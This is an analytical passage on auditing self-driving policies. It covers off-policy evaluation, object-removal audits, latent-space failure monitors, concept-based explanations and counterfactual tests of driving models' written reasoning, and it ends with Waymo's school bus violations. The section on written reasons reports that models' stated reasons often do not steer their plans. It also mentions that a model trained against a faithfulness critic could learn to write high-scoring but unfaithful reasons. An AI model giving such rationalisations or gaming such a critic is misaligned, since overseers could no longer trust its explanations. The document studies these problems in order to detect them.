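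The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the plan with the lowest Ψ. In each state, the test driver then chooses each action in proportion to its share in *x*. The auditor doesn't know *d* or *P* beforehand, so they estimate both from the logs, carry out a third of the test runs, then update the estimates and design the next third.

The resulting test driver deliberately goes where the human driver rarely went, which is harmless only in a simulator. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies designed to collect data efficiently are not guaranteed to be safe. They limit the test driver's expected cost in each state to (1 + *ε*) times that of the policy under test. When *ε* is zero, testing is no more dangerous on average than running the policy itself, but that may still be too dangerous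 for a cyclist, since nobody yet knows whether the policy is safe. *SaVeR* (2024) proves that collecting good evaluation data within a safety limit is intractable for some problems.

### An audit in the Waymax simulator

Li and colleagues tested their method in Waymax, using recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The old driver was the human in each recording. They trained the new policy with the open software from *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) and audited it on scenes not used in training. Each run lasted up to 80 steps of 0.1 seconds.

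Traffic never repeats exactly, so the researchers sorted states into 40 overlapping clusters and controls into 25 cells, for a total of 1,000 combinations. They used five small neural networks to predict the car's motion and estimate how often the policy would visit each combination.

The table gives the root-mean-square error over 50 repetitions, multiplied by 100. The error is relative to the average score from running the policy on every evaluation scene. In the "random" runs, the test driver copied the human 80% of the time and otherwise picked controls at random. All the methods that use test runs also use the logs.

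| Logs | Test runs | Logs alone | Random runs | Policy's own runs | Designed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.80 | 3.41 | 2.87 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.83 | 2.85 | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 2.07 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

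Designed runs had the lowest error in six of the seven rows, and 50 designed runs did better than 200 of the policy's own runs. With 500 logs and 100 test runs, the policy's own runs did slightly better, though that difference is within the margin of error. The advantage of designed runs nearly disappeared at 200 runs, but in a moon-landing game with 1,000 logs and 200 test runs, they still more than halved the mean squared error.

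With 100 of the policy's own runs, adding logs increased the error from 1.55 with 500 logs to 1.88 with 1,000 and 2.07 with 2,000, probably because the extra human driving outnumbered the few runs that reached the blind spots. With designed runs, the error fell as the number of logs increased over the same range.

Li and colleagues don't report the policy's actual score, which makes the errors hard to interpret. The error from logs alone stays close to 3.8 whatever the auditor does. Human drivers in these recordings hardly ever crash, so the logs contain almost no penalties to reweight and the estimate probably stays near zero. If so, the true score is about −0.038, and an error of 2.48 (0.0248 before multiplying by 100) would be about two thirds of it. Even the best rows would be off by about 30%.

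The comparison also leaves out the simplest method, which is to ignore the logs and average the scores from the policy's own runs. If the true score is about −0.038 and each run ends at its first failure, as in V-Max, this average would have an error of at most about 1.4 after 200 runs, which is as good as the designed runs. An auditor who can do hundreds of runs should calculate this average as a check.

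The mathematical guarantee doesn't fully cover this experiment either. For continuous situations such as traffic, the proof assumes that the auditor fixes the clusters without using the data that go into the estimate. Li and colleagues built the clusters partly from the same logs, and they say extending the proof to this case needs further work.

### What the score leaves out

The score in this audit is a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. *Waymax* (2023) defines a collision as an overlap between two bounding boxes seen from above, whatever the objects are. Hitting a pedestrian therefore carries the same penalty as hitting a parked van, regardless of impact speed, and passing five centimetres from a cyclist's elbow carries no penalty.

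However, the score gives much less weight to later crashes. The discount *γ* is 0.9 per tenth of a second, so a crash one second into the run counts for 35% of a crash at the start. After two seconds it counts for 12%, and after five seconds for 0.5%. In the CARE-Drive scene, the oncoming vehicle was 8.5 seconds from collision, so the crash would have come after the run ended. An auditor could therefore estimate this score very accurately and still learn almost nothing about that overtaking decision.

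The score may also penalize the car for collisions it didn't cause. V-Max's main test set-up replays recorded traffic so, as in the Munich tests, other road users can't react to the car. The best policy that Charraut and colleagues trained hit something in 1.74% of scenes but was at fault in only 1.17%. *AETHER* (2026) compared four planners in replayed and reactive traffic. Letting the other vehicles react reduced collisions that were not the planner's fault by 28 percentage points but made no clear difference to at-fault collisions. In replayed traffic, nearly all of the collisions with vehicles that were not the planner's fault were rear-end crashes, and the car had braked hard beforehand in only 6% of them.

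An ethical audit would need separate scores for the car's passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The reweighting makes this fairly easy because the weights depend on where the policy goes, not on what the auditor counts as harm, so the same logs and test runs can supply every score. The auditor would have to record who was involved in each event and choose clusters that distinguish a cyclist from a van.

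The groups would also need to agree on a measure of harm. Counting collisions would ignore the five-centimetre pass, and the Munich planner's risk formula would depend on the forecasts and injury curves discussed earlier. Counting passes closer than 1.5 metres is easy to check, but it treats 1.4 metres and 10 centimetres alike unless the measure also records how far each pass falls short of the limit. The auditor and the developer should agree on the measure before the test, because either could otherwise pick one that gives the result they prefer.

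The design of the test runs would also have to change, because Ψ depends on how often the policy visits a situation, not on how dangerous that situation is. If passing a cyclist makes up 0.1% of the policy's driving and 0.01% of the data, it has a weight of ten, which is a serious gap. But it adds only 0.01 to Ψ, so the solver will assign few test runs to it. The auditor could design a separate set of runs for scenes with cyclists. Li and colleagues leave the design of test runs for the worst outcomes to future work.

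Waymo already reports injury crashes by type of road user. Compared with its benchmark for human drivers, it reports 87 fewer crashes with pedestrians (93%), 56 fewer with cyclists (86%) and 36 fewer with motorcyclists (82%). These figures imply about seven, nine and eight crashes, respectively. With only nine cyclist crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 94%, even if the benchmark is exact. This breakdown is much more useful than a single total, but it doesn't show how the software weighs a cyclist's safety against delay.

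All of these estimates except the road record require the auditor to know the policy's action probabilities, which are its chances of choosing each action in a given state. The developer can calculate them. An outsider needs either the network itself or both an interface that returns the probabilities and some proof that the cars run the same network. A researcher with only roadside video can't make the estimates that depend on these probabilities.

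### When no failure has occurred

If the data contain no failures, reweighting gives an estimate of zero, which gives little indication of how large the risk could be. The rule of three gives an upper limit. If a policy fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 such trials without a collision, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 1 in 100. A single failure in the same number of trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

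Suppose an auditor wants to show that a car hits fewer than one in 100,000 of the cyclists who wobble towards it as it passes them. This takes 300,000 such passes without a collision. If a cyclist wobbles like this once every 1,000 miles, the cars must drive 300 million miles. Waymo's latest safety analysis covers just over 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026. Even if the cars hit none of the wobbling cyclists on those miles, the auditor could only show that the collision rate is below one in 90,000. If one in twenty of these passes happened in the dark, the auditor could only show a rate below one in 4,500 for night-time passes.

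In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Driving that far would have taken the fleets of the time decades or centuries, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence. Waymo has since reached the lower end of that range, but only by carrying passengers for years before the evidence was complete. A good overall record can also hide repeated failures in one uncommon situation, as it did when Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses.

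A simulator can produce 300,000 passes overnight, but if they are small variations on 500 recorded encounters, they are not independent trials, and the real limit may be closer to 3/500, or one in 167. The trials must also resemble the driving the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. A policy that Charraut and colleagues trained on Waymo's recordings got through 97% of Waymo scenes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, but 88% of scenes from nuPlan. Waymo's road record is similarly limited, since its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

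Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, so each subgroup needs enough patients of its own. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. Similarly, a count of zero close passes means little if the company's driving logs record only collisions.

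### Evidence from earlier software

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same policy, but each software update can change the policy. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets a new version every month. With one wobbling cyclist per 1,000 miles, each version meets about 10,000 of them. If a version hits none, the upper limit on its collision rate is about one in 3,300 encounters. Pooling five years of such results would lower the limit to one in 200,000, but only if all 60 versions handled wobbling cyclists in the same way.

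After an update, the auditor can still use logs from the old version, since most updates presumably leave much of the driving unchanged. Off-policy evaluation reweights those logs to reflect how the new version behaves. The weights are close to 1 where the two versions behave alike, so those miles remain nearly as informative as before. But if the update makes the car pass cyclists more closely, the old logs may contain few or no such passes, and the auditor needs new test runs.

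An auditor can't tell from the release notes which situations an update to a learned policy affects, since an update meant to improve parking could also change how the car passes cyclists. The developer could run the old and new versions on the same stored scenes and give the auditor a list of the scenes where the two act differently. The list would miss situations that only the new version gets into, but it would show the auditor where to begin testing.

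## Looking inside trained planners for what drives their decisions

Logs and test runs show how a policy behaves, but often don't show what in the scene caused the behavior. A car that slows near a cyclist may be slowing for her or for the parked van behind her. An auditor who can run the trained network can find out which by changing one part of the planner's input and rerunning it.

### Removing one object at a time

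In *CADET* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues at the carmaker Geely and a Chinese AI institute describe an audit for end-to-end systems that keep an internal list of the objects they perceive. Each entry is a group of numbers representing one vehicle, person or other object. The auditor blanks one entry, reruns the planning stage and measures how far the planned path moves. That distance is the object's influence, and dividing it by the largest influence in the scene gives a figure *I* between 0 and 1.

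A large influence is not a fault in itself, since the planner ought to react to a cyclist in front of the car. The audit therefore also estimates whether each object could physically matter:

*ρ* = *c* × max(*o*, *τ*) × *ω*.

Here *c* is the detector's confidence that the object is there. The overlap *o* measures how far the object, or its predicted movement, covers the strip of road that the car is about to use. The urgency *τ* rises from 0 to 1 as the time to collision gets shorter, and *ω* is a weight for the type of object. The audit then gives each object a suspicion score of *I* × (1 − *ρ*). It flags scores above 0.5, but never flags an object whose *ρ* is 0.6 or more. (The full formula also raises the score of an object whose influence changes with the weather, the road or the time of day, but an audit of single frames can't use this term.)

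Recordings of real traffic aren't labeled to show which reactions are mistakes, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 artificial scenes and wrote a simple planner with two deliberate flaws. It braked near mailboxes in all weather and near billboards when the sun was out. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and an average *ρ* of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.79, well above the threshold. Pedestrians had almost as much influence, averaging 0.74, but their average *ρ* of 0.82 kept the planner's reaction to them from being flagged.

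The audit found 89% of the bad reactions, and 95% of its flags were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of the bad reactions, but only 34% of its flags were correct, because it also flagged people and vehicles that the planner was right to brake for. Its F1 score was 0.50. The audit did clearly better, though on a test that the same researchers designed. With a planner whose bad reactions were weaker, the audit's F1 score fell to 0.61.

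### What moved SparseDrive's plans

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner trained by imitation, on 81 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Removing an object that could physically matter changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an object that could not, so relevant objects had about 9.5 times the influence. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one.

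That last comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame contained about 39 irrelevant objects and, on average, fewer than one clearly relevant object. The largest of 39 small influences will usually be well above their average, even if the planner has no systematic flaw. The result shows that an object with no apparent bearing on the drive can change the plan by about 5%, but not that SparseDrive regularly confuses such objects with real hazards.

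The combined effect of irrelevant objects may be a bigger concern. Removing all of them at once shifted the plan by about 0.11 on the researchers' normalised scale. After they blanked the flagged objects, about 1.6 per frame, the shift was still 0.10. Most of the planner's sensitivity to irrelevant objects therefore seems to come from many small influences, which a test that removes one object at a time can't find. Guo and colleagues plan to add a test for groups of objects.

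Blanking the flagged objects hardly changed the standard error scores. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that these scores don't measure what a planner relies on. Earlier work they cite supports this, finding that the scores barely change even when the planner gets no camera input. But a simpler explanation for their own result is that blanking the objects barely changed the plan. The small change also moved the plan further from the human's path, so some of the "irrelevant" objects may have been useful. A row of parked cars, for example, can show where the road bends.

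Guo and colleagues also found that their test of the repair can be circular. If the repair blanks every object with a low *ρ* and the test then removes those same objects, the plan can't change and the repair gets a perfect score. In the artificial scenes, they avoided this by inserting new irrelevant objects after the audit. They had no such independent test for the nuScenes frames, and they say the improvement measured there is an upper limit.

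### The audit's own ethical choice

Guo and colleagues suggest using the weight *ω* to make people outside vehicles count for more. Suppose a cyclist half hidden by a van is directly ahead, the detector is 30% confident that she is there, and the planner reacts to her more than to anything else. With a weight of 1, *ρ* is 0.3 and her score is 0.7, so the audit would flag the reaction as a mistake and the repair would delete her from the planner's input. With a weight of 2, *ρ* is 0.6 and the audit would not flag the reaction. Whoever sets *ω* therefore decides how confident the detector must be that a person is there before the car's caution towards her counts as justified.

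The width of the strip of road also affects *ρ*. In the nuScenes audit the strip reached 2 metres to each side, which is 1.1 metres beyond the side of a car 1.8 metres wide. A cyclist riding parallel to the car just outside this strip barely overlaps it, if at all, and has no time to collision, so her *ρ* can be low. A planner that kept giving her room might then look suspicious, while one that ignored her would look fine. The influence figure *I* would also be the same whether removing the cyclist moved the planned path half a metre towards her place or half a metre away from it. An auditor interested in her safety should record which way the path moved, because only a move towards her place means that the car had been leaving room for her.

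### Predicting failures from internal signals

Internal access might also help an auditor predict when a planner is about to fail. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this on VAD, another end-to-end planner, with 5,119 frames from nuScenes. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it hit something the human avoided.

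The researchers trained one monitor on 512 numbers from inside the planner and a second on only 24 numbers, which gave the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Each monitor ranked the frames by risk. The table shows how many failures remained after the researchers set aside the riskiest 20% of frames, and how often each monitor ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success.

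| Information given to the monitor | Failures in the remaining 80% | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 31.4% | – |
| Internal signals | 20.0% | 84% |
| Car's motion, command and planned path | 17.1% | 90% |
| All of these | 17.6% | 89% |

Even a perfect monitor could not have got below 14.2%, because it could reject only a fifth of cases and more than a fifth were failures. The monitor without internal signals came close to that limit, and adding them did not improve its result.

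The definition of failure favours a monitor that uses the planned path, since that path is half of the comparison. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on information this monitor did not have. It still did better than the internal signals for plans that touched the edge of the road, with 82% correct rankings against 78%. Neither was good at predicting the close passes that matter most to a cyclist, with only about 70% correct rankings each for plans that came within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian.

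An outside auditor might therefore lose little ability to predict failures if a company provided the planned paths but refused to open its network. Advani and colleagues tested only simple monitors on two networks, the planner and one that maps lanes, with similar results. The planner also never drove, so a better monitor might still get something from the internal signals. But a monitor of this kind predicts disagreement with a human driver. If the human overtook the cyclist and the planner chose to wait, the two paths would soon be more than 2 metres apart, and the cautious plan would count as a failure.

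### Explanations in named concepts

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes CW-Net, a method that researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in Nature in September 2026. They inserted a trained module into the middle of an existing planner. The module turns the planner's internal signals into scores for readable concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and the last part of the planner has to use these scores to choose a path. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled scenes and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions.

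On a private track, a backup braking system repeatedly stopped a Motional car as it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner had reacted to the cyclist, but the score for the cyclist concept was low. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but this experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists and had planned a path that would have hit the cyclist.

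An auditor who watched only the car's behaviour would have passed it. A log of the backup system's interventions would also have exposed the problem, but the concept score gave the driver reason to doubt while the car was still moving. In online studies, one with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, the explanations also helped participants predict what the car would do.

Two cautions apply to explanations of this type. Other concept-based models sometimes use information outside their named concepts, a problem that MIT News calls information leakage. A score of 0.62 instead of 0.61 for "close to cyclist" might carry a trace of something else, such as the weather, which the last part of the planner has learned to use. The explanation also belongs to the planner with the module inside. If a company showed an auditor that version and put the original in its cars, the concepts would describe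 a good copy of the planner on the road. (Motional has an interest in the method's success, and Motional lists its own chief executive, Laura Major, among the engineers behind it.)

### Rules extracted from decisions

An auditor can also try to summarise a policy in a few rules. Inductive logic programming is an established way to do this. The auditor describes each scene with facts, such as "the line is solid" or "the oncoming vehicle is 6 seconds away", and records what the policy did. A program then searches for the shortest set of if–then rules that reproduces most of the decisions. For the cyclist scene, the result might look like this:

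- Overtake if the oncoming vehicle is more than 8 seconds away.
- Overtake if the oncoming vehicle is more than 5 seconds away and the car has waited longer than 20 seconds.
- Otherwise, stay behind.

An auditor would learn from these invented rules that the car accepts 3 seconds less of safety margin after waiting 20 seconds. Nobody wrote that trade-off down, and CADET can't reveal it.

A high overall match between the rules and the policy can mislead. Suppose the rules reproduce 970 of 1,000 decisions, a 97% match, but are wrong in the other 30, which are the only scenes with a cyclist towing a child trailer. The program also can't find a rule about trailers unless somebody included trailers among the facts. The auditor should therefore read the exceptions as closely as the rules, then run new scenes close to each threshold to check whether the policy changes its decision there.

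### Do written reasons steer the car?

Some recent driving models write one or more sentences about the scene before they produce a path. NVIDIA promotes this as a benefit of its Alpamayo model, mentioning "transparency and safety auditing" in *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026). An explanation like "slowing for the cyclist" would be very useful to an auditor if it gave the real reason for the plan. But the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that the text may be a rationalisation that fits the action without having caused it.

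In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects the path it plans. They let a model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model compute a path from the edited version and the same images. One edit deleted the text, and another changed the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. To gauge the size of each shift in the path, they compared it with the shift after blanking the cameras.

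The table gives results for three models on the same set of real driving events. The last column shows how often the path ended on the side named in the model's unedited text.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path matched the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path by 0.64 metres on average, less than a fifth of the effect of the cameras. Removing AutoVLA's text had more effect than changing the decision in it. In a fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

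Agreement between a planner's text and its path is weak evidence that the text drives the path, as AutoVLA shows. On a second set of scenes, AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases, but rewriting the stated decision moved the path only 8% as much as changing the camera input did. The images and the navigation command most likely determine both the text and the path, so the two agree without one causing the other.

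For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the car's path no better than chance. This may be partly because the measure uses the end of the path. A car that nudges right round a truck and then returns to its lane can end up on the left if the road bends that way. On the second set, the median end points of AutoVLA's left and right paths were 7 metres apart, so many of these paths were probably real turns, which are easier to score. Even so, the same medians for Alpamayo-1.5 differed by only one centimetre, and an auditor could not use "left" or "right" in its text to predict where the car would go.

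Other tests gave similar results. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes forcing the driving model SimLingo to write a particular decision in its commentary. The planned path followed that decision only 32% of the time on average, and followed "accelerate" (67%) far more often than "stop" (29%). When the same kind of decision came as an instruction, which SimLingo had been trained to obey, it complied at least 94% of the time. Language can therefore affect this model's plan, but its own commentary has little influence. *GridDriver* (2026) also reports that changing the language had some influence on the plan, but that the effect was not fully consistent.

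*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compares planners trained with different inputs. One that received no images planned about as well as one trained to reason in writing, apparently by relying on the text it received about the situation. This result reflects the benchmark as much as the reasoning, because a benchmark that a planner can pass without images does little to reward reasoning about the scene.

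A model that understands a scene well doesn't necessarily plan well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the error in the planned paths (−0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the two are unconnected. In one scene, Chembu, Rao and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory versions, and its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues did find an effect in the same model, and their result deserves more weight because it comes from hundreds of scenes.

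Developers may be able to strengthen the connection between a model's written reasons and its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a driving model for faithful reasoning as well as for an accurate path. It trains the model on American scenarios and evaluates it on about 20,000 from Germany. A trained critic scores the faithfulness, so the model might learn to write reasons that score well without being faithful. An auditor should repeat the editing test on the finished model. Until a model passes it, its written reasons are better treated as suggestions for what to test than as evidence of why the car acted.

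### Finding what a policy values

CADET, concept scores and edited text help an auditor find out what a policy responds to, which is different from what it values. Removing a cyclist from a scene, for example, reveals almost nothing about how a car trades risk against delay. Two cars may both change their plans by 5% when a cyclist appears, although one would wait a minute behind her and the other would squeeze past after ten seconds. To distinguish them, the auditor has to put two goods in conflict and raise the stakes on one side until the decision changes. If the first car starts to overtake when the oncoming vehicle is 8 seconds away and the second when it is 4 seconds away, the auditor learns something about how each weighs risk against delay.

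A planner's response to a person's characteristics is even easier to misread. A car may leave more room for a child because children move unpredictably, which may be sensible forecasting. It may also do so because its training has led it to give more weight to a child's injury, which may be the kind of weighting by personal characteristics that European approval rules forbid.

An attribute-swap test could help separate them. The auditor takes a recorded scene with a pedestrian or cyclist and edits the images so that the person appears older or younger, or of a different sex or skin colour. The person's position, speed, posture and outline stay the same, as do the rest of the scene and the car's own motion. The auditor then runs the policy on both versions and compares the gap, speed and moment of braking in the two plans. None of the research described here has done this with people, but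 the image edits by Manalu and colleagues offer a pattern to follow. They removed the object given as the reason in a model's output, had people rate the realism of the editing methods, and discarded scenes with visible traces of the edit.

The test needs a control like their paraphrase, a second edit in which the auditor redraws the same person without changing the attribute, or changes only the colour of her jacket. If the redrawing alone moves the path by 10 centimetres, a difference of 8 centimetres between an old and a young cyclist could come from the redrawing rather than from age. The auditor also needs enough scenes to detect small differences. If the difference in gap between the two versions has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres across scenes, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 centimetres requires about 280 scenes.

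When the plans differ, an auditor with internal access can look for the stage responsible. If the detector is less confident about people with darker skin, the fault lies in perception, and it could endanger them even though the planner treats everyone alike. If detection is the same but the car predicts a different path for a child, the auditor can ask the developer to justify the forecast with data on how children move. The auditor can then give the planner identical detections and forecasts for both versions. If the plan still changes, the planner is responding to the attribute itself.

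To test whether that response reflects a value judgment, the auditor would repeat the swap while bringing the oncoming vehicle closer in steps. If the policy stops overtaking one cyclist when the vehicle is 6 seconds away and another when it is 5 seconds away, with the same detections and forecasts, it accepts more risk with the second cyclist. The auditor should also include scenes where the car has no safe option, because a policy could treat everyone alike in ordinary traffic and still favour some people in an emergency.

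## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

On public roads, outsiders depend on what the cars happen to do and on who happens to record it, because they can't edit a scene or choose the stakes. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke a rule that is hard to dispute. Every US state bans drivers from passing a school bus that has stopped, with its signals on, to load or unload children. The rule is an ethical constraint, and obeying it delays a driver only briefly.

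### The violations and the recall

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from media reports and opened an investigation on 17 October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought earlier incidents of this kind likely.

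In 2024, the school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This gave it a better way to find violations, and by 20 November 2025 it had counted 19 by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district's lawyers described these cases in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem, but Waymo refused.

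On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, after it had already updated the software in all of them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to two parts of the software. The first, a feature that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses, had not caused this problem before. The second was a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, which came with a release dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car moved off while the bus's signals were still on.

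Waymo says its corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The earlier fault resembles a ranked controller with two goals in the wrong order, although Waymo hasn't disclosed whether engineers specified that order or training produced it. According to Waymo, the wrong priority caused no visible harm until the software's predictions changed, so road tests before that change could have missed it. Waymo had described twelve acceptance criteria for safety-relevant updates in *Safe to Deploy* (2025), but the recall report doesn't explain how the August release met them.

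### Gaps in the explanation

Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that the Austin school district had filmed 19 violations by 14 November, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's list. The district's count starts in the first week of classes in August, before most cars had the new release.

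The recall describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. But Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed. The district's transport director described both kinds of violation.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past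 the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An audit of the driving network alone would have missed this failure, because Waymo's system let the car proceed on one wrong answer from a person.

Some experts suspect the learned parts of the system. In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, links the violations to a shift towards end-to-end learning. Koopman has raised the same possibility but calls it speculation. Neither cites evidence from inside the company. Waymo uses trained models to predict other road users' behaviour, but it hasn't disclosed whether the August change involved retraining one. It describes the rule about priority vehicles as a designed feature. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether a learned component was at fault.

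Waymo also hasn't explained why its onboard check didn't stop the cars. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this check as a "hard backstop" that tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. It also describes the check as AI-based, and Waymo wrote in 2025 that the main driving model supplies some of the signals the check uses. The check may have had no rule about school buses at the time, received wrong information about the bus's lights, or accepted the remote worker's answer. As with other safety filters, an auditor would need a log of what the check let through to determine which of these happened.

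### Violations after the fix

Five of Austin's first 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. The district concluded, prematurely, that the updates weren't working. The last of the five happened on 14 November, and Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some or all of those cars may have been running the old software.

The later violations are harder to excuse. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars, and two or three more violations followed. The Austin total reached 24 by mid-January. The NTSB added another violation, on 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

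On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked and can lead to a new recall. NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car supposedly had the fix. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the total is confidential, but an outsider can estimate a minimum. NHTSA knew of Austin's first 19 violations because one of its directors asked Waymo about them in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). If its count includes all 19, there must have been at least 20 incidents after the fix and 39 altogether. News reports describe only about half a dozen later violations in Austin, so either NHTSA knows of many incidents that never became public, or it counts them differently.

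Waymo told Bot Mutiny's sources, Reuters and TechCrunch, that it had received no citations since March. At the previous winter's rate, it would have received about eight more in Austin during the roughly 20 school weeks between then and early November. If Waymo's statement is complete, the lack of citations is good evidence that its cars improved there. It is weaker evidence about other cities, because a citation requires a camera or a witness. Atlanta schools had counted nine violations by January, according to Education Week (2026), and Koopman notes that reports from there depended on people seeing the violations happen.

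By late 2026 neither agency had announced a cause for the later violations. Nobody had reported a collision in any of the school bus incidents. (A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but no bus appears to have been involved, and NHTSA is investigating that crash separately.)

### A more assertive fleet

Meanwhile, people in San Francisco had noticed that Waymo's cars were driving less courteously. In June 2025, SFist (2025) described cars that began rolling at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had quite cleared the road. In December, the Wall Street Journal published *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). One man told Bindley that a Waymo had started accelerating as soon as he got past its front end. Police in San Bruno had stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

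Waymo confirmed that it had made its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a product director, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He also described a trade-off between rules, in which the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Another Waymo director, David Margines, argued that assertive cars are safer because other people can predict them, though SFist had not seen the data behind this. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said Waymo maintained that it had not set out to make the cars bend rules.

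These arguments are reasonable, since hesitant automated cars do get hit from behind. But the driving that saves passengers time also leaves pedestrians in the crosswalk with a smaller safety margin. One San Francisco resident admitted to Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself, but didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when that was safe.

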